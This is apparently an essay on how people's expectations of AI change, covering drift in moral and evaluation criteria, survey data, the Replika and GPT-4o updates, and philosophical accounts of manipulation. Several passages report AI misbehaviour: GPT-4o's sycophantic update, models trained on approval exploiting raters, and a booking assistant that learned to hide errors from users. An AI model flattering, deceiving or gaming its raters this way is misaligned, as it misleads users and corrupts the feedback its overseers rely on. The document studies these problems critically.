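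Moral choices can be unstable too. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), 404 people decided which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session. People departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. An AI trained on people's choices was worse at predicting the least consistent participants, by 5 to 16 percentage points depending on the method.

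Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI should follow some of these changes and ignore others. Some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them or just been tired, and it's impossible to tell which from their choices alone. The study was about kidneys rather than AI, but an AI company has the same problem when a user approves of an answer in March and rejects a similar one in June.

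This kind of instability can't easily explain the Chatbot Arena results, because random changes in individual judgments tend to cancel out over a million votes. But they can shift the average by chance in a study where 63 people each judged one repeated idea.

### Changing the standard to fit the AI

People sometimes don't know what they want from an AI until they see what it does. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals who build products with language models use a tool to evaluate how well a model picked out names from tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the model's answers, but grading also changed their criteria. The researchers call this criteria drift.

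Some of these changes made the criteria stricter, because participants added requirements when they saw kinds of mistakes they hadn't thought of. Other changes made the criteria looser. Two participants began by failing any answer that included a word that wasn't a proper noun. After they saw how often the model broke this rule, they wanted to require only that most of the words be proper nouns. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," said another participant, who was unsure how the model should treat hashtags.

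The participants may have been right to loosen a rule if seeing reasonable answers break it showed them it was unnecessarily strict. But they may also have given up on a sensible requirement because the model couldn't meet it. A single session with nine people can't show how often each happens or whether the new criteria last.

In a follow-up, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) interviewed five dietitians, five math teachers and ten people who had received help from such experts. Participants wrote criteria for an AI's advice before seeing any answers, then revised the criteria after reading answers from three models. Experts often added rules against mistakes they had just seen. After one model recommended a paleo diet for weight loss, a dietitian wrote that answers shouldn't include it.

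But participants also began to require things the models were already doing. After one model opened its answer by saying whether a breakfast cereal was a good choice, a dietitian added a rule that answers should begin with such a judgment. Experts who had first focused on facts added requirements for bulleted lists and an encouraging tone. Different groups' criteria became more alike, probably because everyone had read the same answers. Szymanski and colleagues suggest having experts write their criteria before they see any output, so that the AI's answers don't influence the criteria used to judge them.

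If people base their standards on what they have seen AI do, that could explain the apparent contradiction between these sessions and the Chatbot Arena results. Someone who sees better chatbots may come to expect more, while someone who sees only a model that keeps breaking a rule may decide the rule was too strict.

### Surveys of what people find acceptable

Surveys can measure normative expectations more directly if the same question is asked more than once. In 2023 and 2024, Pew Research Center, an American survey organization, asked teenagers whether it was acceptable for students to use ChatGPT for different kinds of schoolwork. Pew's *Topline questionnaire* (2023) gives the 2023 figures, and AI for Education's *New Pew Study Reveals Growing Teen ChatGPT Use* gives the corresponding figures for 2024. Both sets of figures cover only teens who had heard of ChatGPT.

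| Use of ChatGPT | Acceptable in 2023 | Acceptable in 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researching new topics | 69% | 68% |
| Solving math problems | 39% | 37% |
| Writing essays | 20% | 23% |

These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Over the same year, the share of all teens who had used ChatGPT for schoolwork doubled from 13% to 26%, according to Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. teens have used ChatGPT for schoolwork*. So use can grow quickly while opinions about what is acceptable hardly change, at least over a year.

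Readers can easily infer a false trend from these surveys. Pew also published 2024 figures for all teens, including the fifth who hadn't heard of ChatGPT and so weren't asked what was acceptable. In those figures, 54% accepted using it for research. Someone who compared this with the 69% from 2023 would think that acceptance had fallen sharply.

In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 79% of teens who had heard a lot about ChatGPT thought it was acceptable to use it for research, compared with 61% of those who had heard a little. The first group were also more likely to have used it for schoolwork (56% compared with 18%). Pew found a similar gap in acceptance in 2023. Using ChatGPT may make teens more accepting of it, but teens who already approve of it may also be more likely to try it. Pew surveyed different teens each year, so it couldn't tell whether individual teens became more accepting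 after they started using it.

In a later Pew survey, McClain, Anderson and colleagues report a further increase in use. By autumn 2025, 54% of American teens had used chatbots for help with schoolwork. The question now covered chatbots in general instead of only ChatGPT, so the new wording may explain some of the increase. The figure also doesn't measure what teens consider acceptable.

### Why a norm might change suddenly

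A year without change doesn't mean a norm is settled. *Shaping New Norms for AI* (Baronchelli, 2023) describes three ways norms for AI can form. Governments can pass laws. Less formal authorities, such as universities and scientific journals, can set rules for their own members, as several journals did when they quickly decided that ChatGPT couldn't be an author. Norms can also emerge without anyone in charge, as people adjust to what others around them do, and norm drift is of this third kind.

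Models and experiments suggest that such norms form in two stages. At first, sometimes for a long time, several norms compete and none gets far ahead. Then one gains a small lead by chance and quickly takes over. It isn't necessarily the best one, because people benefit mainly from following the same norm as everyone else. Baronchelli wondered in 2023 whether readers would soon be annoyed by imperfect English that ChatGPT could have fixed or suspicious of text it had polished, and either attitude could have become normal.

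An established norm can also fall suddenly if enough people refuse to follow it. In naming-game experiments, where players try to agree on a name for something, a committed minority of about 25% was enough to change the whole group's choice. Baronchelli points out that AI accounts online could help a minority reach this size, and that a chatbot could push people toward a behavior by leading them to believe it is normal.

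This theory fits some standards better than others. A student who uses AI for an essay cares whether her classmates and teachers think that is cheating, so the norm depends on what others accept, but a person who finds a chatbot's answer too vague can reject it whatever anyone else thinks. That may be why "both are bad" votes climbed through most of the period instead of staying flat and then tipping. Baronchelli deliberately uses "norm" broadly, for everything from laws to habits, so he doesn't specify how each kind of standard would change.

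### Standards for honesty, privacy and supervision

The evidence for rising standards is about the quality of answers, and doesn't show that people have become less willing to accept an AI that misleads them, collects personal information or acts without permission. A vote on Chatbot Arena combines everything a voter likes or dislikes about two answers, including accuracy, detail and style. A voter who doesn't notice an invented fact may even choose the answer that contains it. Voters could therefore come to expect much better answers without becoming stricter about honesty.

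The closest evidence on privacy suggests that people are becoming more accepting. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people became more comfortable with the idea of sharing intimate information with chatbots, though the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot. On supervision, programmers are using automatic approval in Claude Code more, but that doesn't show whether they think less checking is right.

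If adaptation-level theory is right, there is reason to expect people's standards to rise where AI visibly improves, because better products raise their reference point. Where all the chatbots they use share the same fault, their reference point would stay the same, or fall if they once expected better. A traveler might now reject an itinerary that would have delighted her in 2023, but still not mind when a chatbot guesses a closing time.

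Researchers could test this by saving a set of answers with known faults, such as an invented closing time or an unnecessary request for personal details, and showing them to the same people every year. They would first ask whether people noticed each fault, then whether they found the answer acceptable. If people noticed the faults just as often but minded them less, their threshold for an acceptable answer would have fallen. Chen and colleagues propose using known faults in this way to distinguish a higher threshold from closer scrutiny. Researchers could get a second measure by repeating Niszczota and Antoniou's survey, which paid people to identify a shared norm, every year with the same scenarios.

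## What happens when a familiar AI is changed

While a familiar AI stays the same, people have no reason to say which of its answers they check or how they want it to talk to them. An update can show both users and the company how much users had come to rely on the old behavior.

### How a more accurate AI can lower a team's results

Bansal and colleagues imagine a doctor who has learned to trust an AI's readmission predictions for elderly patients. The developer then replaces the AI, which is 95% accurate, with one that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. Suppose each version judges 1,000 patients. The old one makes 50 mistakes, all on younger patients, and the doctor catches them because she checks those cases. The new one makes 20 mistakes, all on elderly patients, and she misses them because she has learned not to check. The team therefore makes 20 more mistakes than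 before, even though the AI makes 30 fewer.

Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible with a user's mental model if the new version is right wherever she trusted the AI and the old version was right. Let m(x) mean that she trusts the AI on case x, and let A(x, h(x)) mean that version h gives the right answer. An update from h₁ to h₂ is compatible if, for every x,

m(x) and A(x, h₁(x)) ⇒ A(x, h₂(x)).

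Developers can rarely track what each user trusts, so the paper also defines a compatibility score, the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right. In the doctor's case, the old AI was right about 950 patients and the new one is right about 930 of those, so the score is 98%. This high score doesn't reflect that she misses every new mistake, because it counts all cases equally, whether or not she checks them.

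The researchers tested the idea with an online game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. Players could accept its answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or work out the answer themselves for no pay. Marvin began with 80% accuracy, so accepting everything earned nothing on average. Players made money only by learning where it failed, for example on blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, some players got a version with 85% accuracy. If the new version failed only on small blue squares, results improved. If it failed on objects it used to get right, players did worse than those whose AI hadn't improved, because they had to learn its weaknesses again.

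Ordinary training does little to prevent this. When the researchers trained a model to predict hospital deaths from 5,000 records instead of 200, it performed better overall but got wrong 60% of the cases that the earlier version had got right. Developers can add a penalty for such new errors:

L_c = L + λ_c · D,

where L is the ordinary measure of error, D applies that measure only to cases the old version got right, and λ_c sets how much those cases count. A moderate penalty made updates more compatible at little cost in accuracy, but a high degree of compatibility could cost a lot.

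This approach protects only right answers, which limits its use for chatbots. Users may have come to rely on flattery or romance, which have no right answer, and the company may consider the old behavior a fault.

### Whether people notice an unannounced change

In *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025), 252 people used face recognition to look for matches to Civil War portraits. Over eight searches, the researchers switched at random between a Microsoft model from 2017 and one from 2021. The older model returned an average of 378 possible matches and the newer one 20. After each search, participants saw the number of results from that search and the previous one, and said whether they thought the model had changed. They were right 49% of the time. They reported a change in 57% of the cases where the model had changed and 62% of the cases where it hadn't.

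Participants still rated the newer model as more accurate, at 34 compared with 18 on a scale from −100 to 100. An update can therefore change people's opinion of an AI even if they can't tell it happened. But the portrait usually changed between searches too, which gave participants another explanation for different results, and they had used the tool only briefly. Someone who has talked to the same chatbot every day for a year may notice much more.

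The researchers also asked 10 regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying such portraits, to keep diaries for two weeks. They knew about the new model and could switch between the two, so this part of the study tested their preferences, not whether they would have noticed a change. They chose the newer model for 54 photos, the older one for 27 and both for 19. One user preferred the older model's long lists because hunting through them was more enjoyable, which the developer couldn't have learned from accuracy figures alone.

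### Replika removes erotic role-play

On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika, an AI companion app, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexually inappropriate content. Replika tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users everywhere without warning them. The feature had been part of a paid subscription, and about half of users had a romantic relationship with their companion. When users tried to continue the role-play, the companion now answered, "let's change the subject".

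In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues analyzed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from 23 to 141 a day. Much of this increase came from people posting more, but the negative share also rose, from about 25% to 38%. There was no such rise in the same weeks of 2022. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321.

Posts containing phrases linked to mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. The phrases are a crude measure. When the researchers read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious problems such as depression, only 34 explicitly mentioned mental health struggles. Of those 34, 32 blamed the changes to Replika.

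Many users saw the new filter as a change in someone they knew. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that they described their companions as "lobotomized". *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about AI romance, found that some users took such restrictions for a change in personality rather than in company policy.

On March 24, seven weeks after the Italian order, Replika's parent company let people who had joined before February 1 return to the earlier version, including the erotic role-play. That version had shaped what these users expected from Replika. Newer users didn't get the option.

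De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the option to go back would reduce mourning, by asking 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. People who imagined that their companion had turned cold rated their mourning at 51 out of 100. The rating fell to 39 when they could return to the old version, still well above the 8 among people who imagined no change and no option to go back.

In another experiment, some users imagined that their companion could now talk to more than 8,000 people at once and be in love with over 600 of them. They agreed that this was a technical improvement, but rated how much they would mourn at 40, compared with 14 for people who imagined no change. An upgrade can therefore disrupt a relationship, just as it can disrupt a doctor's habits of checking. However, these users were guessing how they would react to imaginary updates, and the Reddit posts alone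 can't establish that the update harmed anyone's health.

### OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one user complained that it called people brilliant, visionary and even divine, and described this as manipulation. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

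OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the role of user feedback. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer training data. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This is the company's own early assessment, published without supporting measurements, but it fits the experiments in which training on approval taught models to exploit their raters.

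User feedback also influenced the decision to release the update. The small number of users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company went with the users' reactions and later called this "the wrong call".

An average rating can hide a serious problem. Suppose users give 70% of answers a thumbs-up, and flattery raises this to 80% for 95 of every 100 users but lowers it to 10% for the other 5. The average still rises to 76.5%. The problem would be even harder to see in the ratings if the users harmed by flattery also enjoyed it.

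OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to let concerns about behavior block a release even when ratings are good, and to announce subtle updates. It had also said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help if people tire of flattery, but less if they come to want it.

In this case, users' expectations and the model's behavior shaped each other within a week. Users' approval had helped make the model more agreeable, and then complaints showed that at least some users also expected it not to fawn over them. OpenAI also said that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, a change it hadn't focused on. Flattery does more damage when someone wants personal advice than when they want help with a spreadsheet.

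### GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o

By August 2025, GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). OpenAI removed it the day it launched GPT-5. Existing conversations would open in the closest GPT-5 equivalent, according to release notes quoted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025).

| Date | What OpenAI did |
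| --- | --- |
| August 7, 2025 | Launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
| August 8 | Promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers |
| August 12 | Restored it for all paying users and promised "plenty of notice" before any retirement |
| August 15 | Began making GPT-5 warmer |
| September 27 | Confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models during sensitive or emotional conversations |
| January 29, 2026 | Announced that it would retire GPT-4o |
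| February 13, 2026 | Retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, except for some business uses |

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from August 6 to 14. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and 27% expressed attachment to it. One person had used it as a partner in a creative business, and another said that without GPT-4o, the companion they called Rui no longer existed.

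Others objected to losing the choice. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. This was a normative expectation that nobody had needed to voice while the old model was still available. Posts that described the change as "forced" or "imposed" by OpenAI were more than three times as likely as other posts to mention users' rights, though only 31 posts used such language.

The model that people wanted back had itself changed over time. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year, including the flattering one that it reversed. Users may have missed some of these changes, or found them small enough to fit the character they knew. A sudden removal and a new name were much harder to miss, so some people may have judged GPT-5 more harshly because they knew it was new. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the complaint that GPT-4o's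 successors had lost their empathy, and rejected it. But users had also complained about style, which can change even when empathy doesn't.

A wider study, *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026), found a similar reaction on Reddit, using language models to classify posts from before and after each major release. After GPT-5 came out, the negative share of posts about OpenAI's models rose by 10.3 percentage points and the positive share fell by 3.5. Complaints about removed features and forced upgrades increased, then fell after GPT-5.1 came out.

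New models don't always get this reception. When Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, the share of posts about its models that were negative fell by 10.5 percentage points, probably because its programming tool, Claude Code, became available to many more people. Negative posts can also increase for reasons other than people missing an old model. The largest increase in their share, 16 points, followed the release of DeepSeek R1, when a rush of new users met errors and downtime.

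The protest affected later models as well as the old one. Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* that OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer in response to feedback that it was too formal. OpenAI said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. When it announced GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI (2026) said that feedback from people who wanted GPT-4o back had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more control over warmth and tone. The expectations people had formed while using GPT-4o limited how OpenAI could make its successors talk.

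According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company retired GPT-5.1, one of GPT-4o's successors, from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, less than a month after retiring GPT-4o.

### How many people minded

These cases show that some people reacted strongly, but not how common such reactions were. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts. Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages up to March 2026, but they came from 6,270 accounts, and 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week in August 2025. The Replika posts came from 3,784 people, when the app had around 2.5 million active users. Most people who lost these features left no public record of whether they were upset, relieved or indifferent.

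OpenAI reported that by January 2026, only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. This is limited evidence that most users accepted the change, because OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying users and most people couldn't choose it. If 1 user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. Even 0.1% is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. The figure also leaves out anyone who gave up on ChatGPT after August, and it doesn't separate people who preferred the new default from those who stayed with it out of habit.

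Wu found that protest posts peaked around the final retirement in February, even though users had 15 days' notice this time. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 29% mentioned users' rights, and 28% said nothing else was an adequate replacement. The posts came from a hashtag created to save the model, so these figures describe the campaigners, not ChatGPT users in general.

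### Whether giving way respected users

The best argument for bringing GPT-4o back is that people had arranged their work and private lives around it, and OpenAI had given them no time to adjust. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the sudden removal a mistake. It argues that people should get at least several months to move to another model, unless keeping the old one risks a catastrophe. That seems right however the attachment arose, because even someone who depends too much on a chatbot is probably worse off losing it overnight.

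The objection is that GPT-4o had helped to create the wish to keep it. Days before the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If protest can save a model, the models that create the strongest attachments will be the hardest to retire, even if nobody intended this. The company may also profit from these attachments. Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit* complained that OpenAI had got people hooked and then put the model behind a $20-a-month subscription.

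Temporarily restoring an old model gives its users the notice they should have had in the first place, and it needn't affect anyone else. If a company instead makes its next default model warmer to resemble the old one, it also changes what newcomers learn to expect, including people who never asked for warmth. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmer chatbots made people more attached without seeming more helpful. Optional tone settings are a better response than a warmer default because they provide warmth to people who ask for it without changing the model for everyone else. Replika's cutoff date similarly limited who was affected, although the company also faced refund demands.

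Within about a day of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5, OpenAI promised to bring the old model back. Most people could not have got used to GPT-5 by then, so OpenAI never found out how much of the anger would have faded after a few weeks. A company could learn this by keeping some users on the old model for another three months while moving others to the new one immediately, then asking both groups, including anyone who had cancelled, which model they wanted. Hiding the models' names during a final comparison would help distinguish dislike of the new model from dislike of losing the old one.

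## Whether shaping expectations is manipulation

The people who campaigned to keep GPT-4o were defending a model that had probably helped to create their attachment to it. Some would call that manipulation, while others would say that people grow fond of many things they use every day. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and five cases help to show where their accounts come apart:

- A travel chatbot warns each new user that it sometimes guesses closing times and that she should check them.
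- A booking assistant hides an error, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to do, and its user believes she has a ticket.
- A chatbot's warm manner makes people more likely to believe that AI is conscious, as in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues.
- A chatbot keeps making small mistakes until its users put up with more of them, although nobody planned this.
- A company lets its coding agent work without asking permission by default, as Anthropic did, and announces the change.

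### Secrecy, reasoning, mistakes and indifference

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which offers a person reasons, and from coercion, which leaves her only one acceptable option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* points out that these distinctions leave open whether every other kind of influence is manipulation.

One popular view is that manipulation is hidden. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it as intentional, covert influence on someone's decisions that exploits weaknesses in how they make them. Influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by asking themselves what was affecting them. Lying is one way to manipulate people, but it can also be done with true information. For example, a psychiatrist who advertises to people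 looking for a doctor probably isn't manipulating anyone, but he is if he targets people who seem depressed at the hours when they feel worst.

Susser and colleagues add that people stop noticing a technology once they are used to it, which makes its influence easier to hide. A traveler who has used a chatbot for a year may no longer notice its tone, though it still affects what she believes.

Klenk objects in *(Online) Manipulation* that some manipulation is open. In one example, a marketing expert called Zaire sees more and more ads for baby products as she approaches thirty. She knows exactly how advertisers target her and tries to ignore the ads, but she begins to wonder whether she should have children after all. Klenk also worries that the secrecy view could put responsibility on victims. If they can end the manipulation by seeing through it, governments may decide to educate the public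 instead of restraining the manipulators. An AI company could similarly explain on a help page that its chatbot's warmth encourages attachment, but the warmth might still influence users just as much.

Susser and colleagues have a partial answer, because they count a failed attempt to hide an influence as attempted manipulation. That covers a sales trick that the customer spots in time, but not the case of Zaire, who understood a trick and felt its effect anyway.

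On Klenk's account, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether his method shows her any reasons she may have for it. Klenk first called this carelessness, but renamed it indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation* because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan in great detail. Manipulation in this sense needn't be wrong. Parents manipulate small children who can't yet follow reasons, and Klenk suspects this is often permissible.

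Others define manipulation as influence that gets around a person's reasoning, with subliminal messages as the classic example. Klenk quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's version, in which an action is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage someone's capacity to reflect. This makes manipulation a matter of degree, which suits AI products. But the definition may be too broad. It could count graphic pictures of diseased lungs as manipulation because they give most smokers no new information, though few people would call them that.

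The philosopher Robert Noggle thinks that flattery, gaslighting and emotional blackmail all work by causing mistakes. He calls this the Mistake Account in his 2025 book *Manipulation*, and a March 2026 notice in *Forthcoming Articles & Letters* announces a new article in which he discusses its four main elements. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes and rejects his earlier version, from 1996. In that version, a manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator considers the norms for belief, desire or emotion. The mistake can therefore be a false belief, or a craving or feeling that doesn't fit the situation.

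The table applies each account to the five cases. The verdicts are applications of the accounts, not the philosophers' own.

| Case | Is it secret, intended influence? | Does it get around reasoning? | Does it cause a mistake? | Is someone indifferent to reasons? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest warning | No | No | No | Only if the company wanted fewer complaints by any means |
| Hidden booking error | Yes, if an AI can intend things | Partly | Yes | Yes, if an AI can have aims |
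| Warm manner | Partly | Largely | Probably | Yes, if the company chose warmth just to keep users |
| Standards worn down by small mistakes | No, because nobody intended it | Yes | Possibly | No, because nobody had an aim |
| Announced default | No for people who read the announcement | Partly | Only if the default is bad for the user | Depends on why the company relied on a default |

The accounts can differ even on the honest warning. Suppose a company tries ten true warnings and keeps the one that leads to the fewest complaints, without checking anything else. On Klenk's account it has manipulated its users, because it would have used any wording that reduced complaints, regardless of what users learned from it. On the other accounts it has done nothing wrong, since the warning is open and true. Klenk's verdict seems harsh, but the company should have measured whether users started checking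 closing times. The warning informed them if that was why they complained less, but it may only have lowered their standards if they checked no more than before.

The hidden booking error is awkward for the view that manipulation bypasses reasoning, even though it seems like the easiest case. The user reasons well. She believes she has a ticket, so she packs and goes to the airport. Noggle's account handles this better because the user's mistake is the false belief itself.

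On the 1996 version of Noggle's account, whether a chatbot's warm manner is manipulative depends on what its developers think. A developer might make the chatbot talk about its feelings so that people will believe it is conscious. This is manipulation if he thinks it isn't conscious, but not if he sincerely believes it is, because then he isn't trying to cause what he regards as a mistake. If he never considers the question and just wants people to enjoy the chatbot, he isn't manipulating their beliefs about its consciousness, even if those beliefs change just as much. On Klenk's account, he may still be manipulating them into coming back.

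Defaults are a familiar problem in the debate over "nudges", which steer people by changing how a choice is set up without removing options. Susser and colleagues think only some nudges are manipulative. Nutrition labels openly help people think. Putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly manipulates them, because it works outside their awareness and exploits a bias, though its benefits might still justify it. An announced default for a coding agent falls between these two cases. If users had been approving every request by reflex, as Anthropic suspected, an automated review might correct a weakness instead of exploiting one. But the default also affects people who never read the announcement, and new users may not realize there was ever an alternative.

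### Four things to look for in an AI system

These accounts mainly concern human manipulators, whose aims we can at least ask about. For AI systems that influence people without anyone intending it, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes looking at incentive, intent, covertness and harm. It doesn't combine these into a single definition, because each is hard to measure and people disagree about which are essential.

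| What to look for | Meaning | Possible test | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incentive | Influencing the person raises the AI's reward in training | Map causes and look for a path from the AI's actions to its reward that passes through the person | The AI may never learn to act on it |
| Intent | The behavior comes from something like planning for its effects | Change what an action leads to and see whether the behavior adapts | Researchers don't agree on a measure |
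| Covertness | The person doesn't know how the AI is trying to change her | Ask her, or test how well she can predict the system | She may be wrong, and the question may suggest an answer |
| Harm | The AI's action leaves her worse off overall | Compare her with how she would have been without it | Someone has to decide what counts as worse |

In the booking case, the path for the incentive test runs from the assistant's message to whether the user believes she has a ticket, then to whether she presses thumbs-up, and then to the reward. Requiring such a path is weaker than requiring the influence incentive in the formal models, which exists only if every best policy changes the person. Manipulative habits can also come from imitation, since a language model can pick them up from the novels and websites in its training data.

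Intent in this framework describes behavior, so a system can have it without having a mind, and its designers remain responsible either way. Carroll and colleagues discuss several definitions. Under one, by the researcher Hal Ashton, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. The foresight condition is the hardest to check, because a language model's predictions about the world are stored somewhere in its billions of parameters.

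Another approach is to test whether a system would change its behavior if its actions had different effects. With the booking assistant, researchers could sometimes show users the error message and tell the assistant whether the user can see it. If the assistant hides errors only from users who can't see them, its behavior depends on what the user can find out, which is some evidence of planning. If it stays silent either way, training may just have taught it never to mention errors.

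Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They call an influence persuasion if the person knows about it and agrees to it, and coercion if the person knows about it but doesn't agree. Zaire's case is also a problem for this view, because she knows what the advertisers are doing and doesn't agree to it, but nobody has taken away any of her options. It seems better to treat covertness as a common sign of manipulation than as a requirement.

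The most interesting case on these measures is when a chatbot's small mistakes gradually lower users' standards. If a company trains its chatbot on ratings, lower standards can mean fewer bad ratings, so there can be an incentive to lower them. Users may not notice the change, and it may harm them, so the case may meet every measure except intent. Carroll and colleagues are reluctant to drop intent from the definition, because a system that tries things at random might do something covert and harmful once by accident. As a middle way for cases such as generative AI, *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* suggests asking whether the influence was accidental instead of whether anyone intended it.

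Whether this is manipulation is partly an empirical question, because it depends on why the AI's mistakes continue. If nobody knows how to fix them, their effect on people's standards is an accident, though the company is still responsible for selling a faulty product. If each round of training preserves the mistakes because users have stopped complaining, the effect is no longer accidental, and "manipulation" becomes a reasonable word for it. The case also changes once the company knows why complaints are falling. A manager who cancels a repair because users have merely got used to the fault is relying on that habit to keep them quiet.

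People also disagree about what makes manipulation harmful. Susser and colleagues think it always does some harm, even when it leads people toward their own goals, because it leaves them unable to understand why they acted as they did. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their work, argues that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so claims that a technology reduces autonomy need evidence. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two separate reasons why manipulation is wrong: it fails to respect people as agents, and it replaces their choices with those of outsiders, who usually know less about their lives. The second reason is less certain when an AI has read years of someone's messages and may know a lot about their life, though the company that set the AI's goals still doesn't.

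### Why approval afterward proves little

Asking people whether they are glad that an AI changed them doesn't settle whether it manipulated them, because the change can affect their answer. In the formal models, Bob approves of conspiracy theories once a recommender has converted him to them, and his approval shows only that the conversion worked.

Suppose a company asks 100 new users whether confiding in a chatbot every day would be good for them, and 20 say yes. A year later, 75 say yes. The 55 who changed their minds may have discovered something valuable that they couldn't have appreciated before, or a year of warm replies may have changed what they want from a friend. We might see the same shift if we asked 100 new piano students about practicing every day, and most of us would consider that a good change.

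Even a carefully designed test can have this problem. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose several limits on how an AI may change people's preferences. One, called reflective endorsement, requires that

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε,

where τ is everything that happened, θ_T is the person's preferences at the end, and D measures how dissatisfied those preferences make her with what happened. The small number ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers will allow. Now suppose that a chatbot gives a traveler 20 wrong guesses in every 100 facts, and that she will tolerate 10. If D is simply the number of mistakes above what she tolerates, it starts at 10. If she comes to tolerate 25, it falls to 0, and the chatbot passes the test because it wore her down.

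Kanwal and Tran don't rely on endorsement alone. They would also limit how far the AI moves someone from where she would have been under a baseline policy, such as minimal intervention. The gap at time t is

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀]),

where π is the AI's policy, π₀ is the baseline and d is a measure of distance. The gap may never exceed a limit δ, and its sum over the whole period may not exceed a budget B. If the traveler would otherwise have gone on tolerating 10 mistakes, and the chatbot raises this by 1 a month, a limit of δ = 5 would catch the drift in the sixth month. She could be perfectly happy at that point, and the chatbot would still fail.

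They describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits total distance. A sudden jump of 5 in the first month would satisfy it, though the budget might still rule it out. Limiting total distance is an advantage against slow drift, because a limit on monthly change alone would let small steps continue forever.

Choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest that for educational software the baseline might be a human tutor, since a pupil who learns nothing isn't a sensible standard. They also accept that staying close to the baseline is the wrong goal when someone's existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence.

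Another of their limits is that an AI should not, on average, make people more wrong about facts that shape their preferences, whether or not they approve of its influence. The honest warning clearly meets this limit, while the hidden booking error violates it even if the user is content. The limit is harder to apply to the warm manner, because there is no settled evidence about AI consciousness to check people's beliefs against. It also doesn't cover standards that have gradually dropped if users know exactly how often the chatbot is wrong.

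### Asking people in advance

An AI can't have influenced what people said before they used it, so their earlier judgment seems more reliable than their later one. Carroll and colleagues suggest, for example, that Meta could ask people how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month and have its recommender follow the answer. They would also ask people afterward whether they approve of any change. Approval both before and after a change is much better evidence than approval only afterward.

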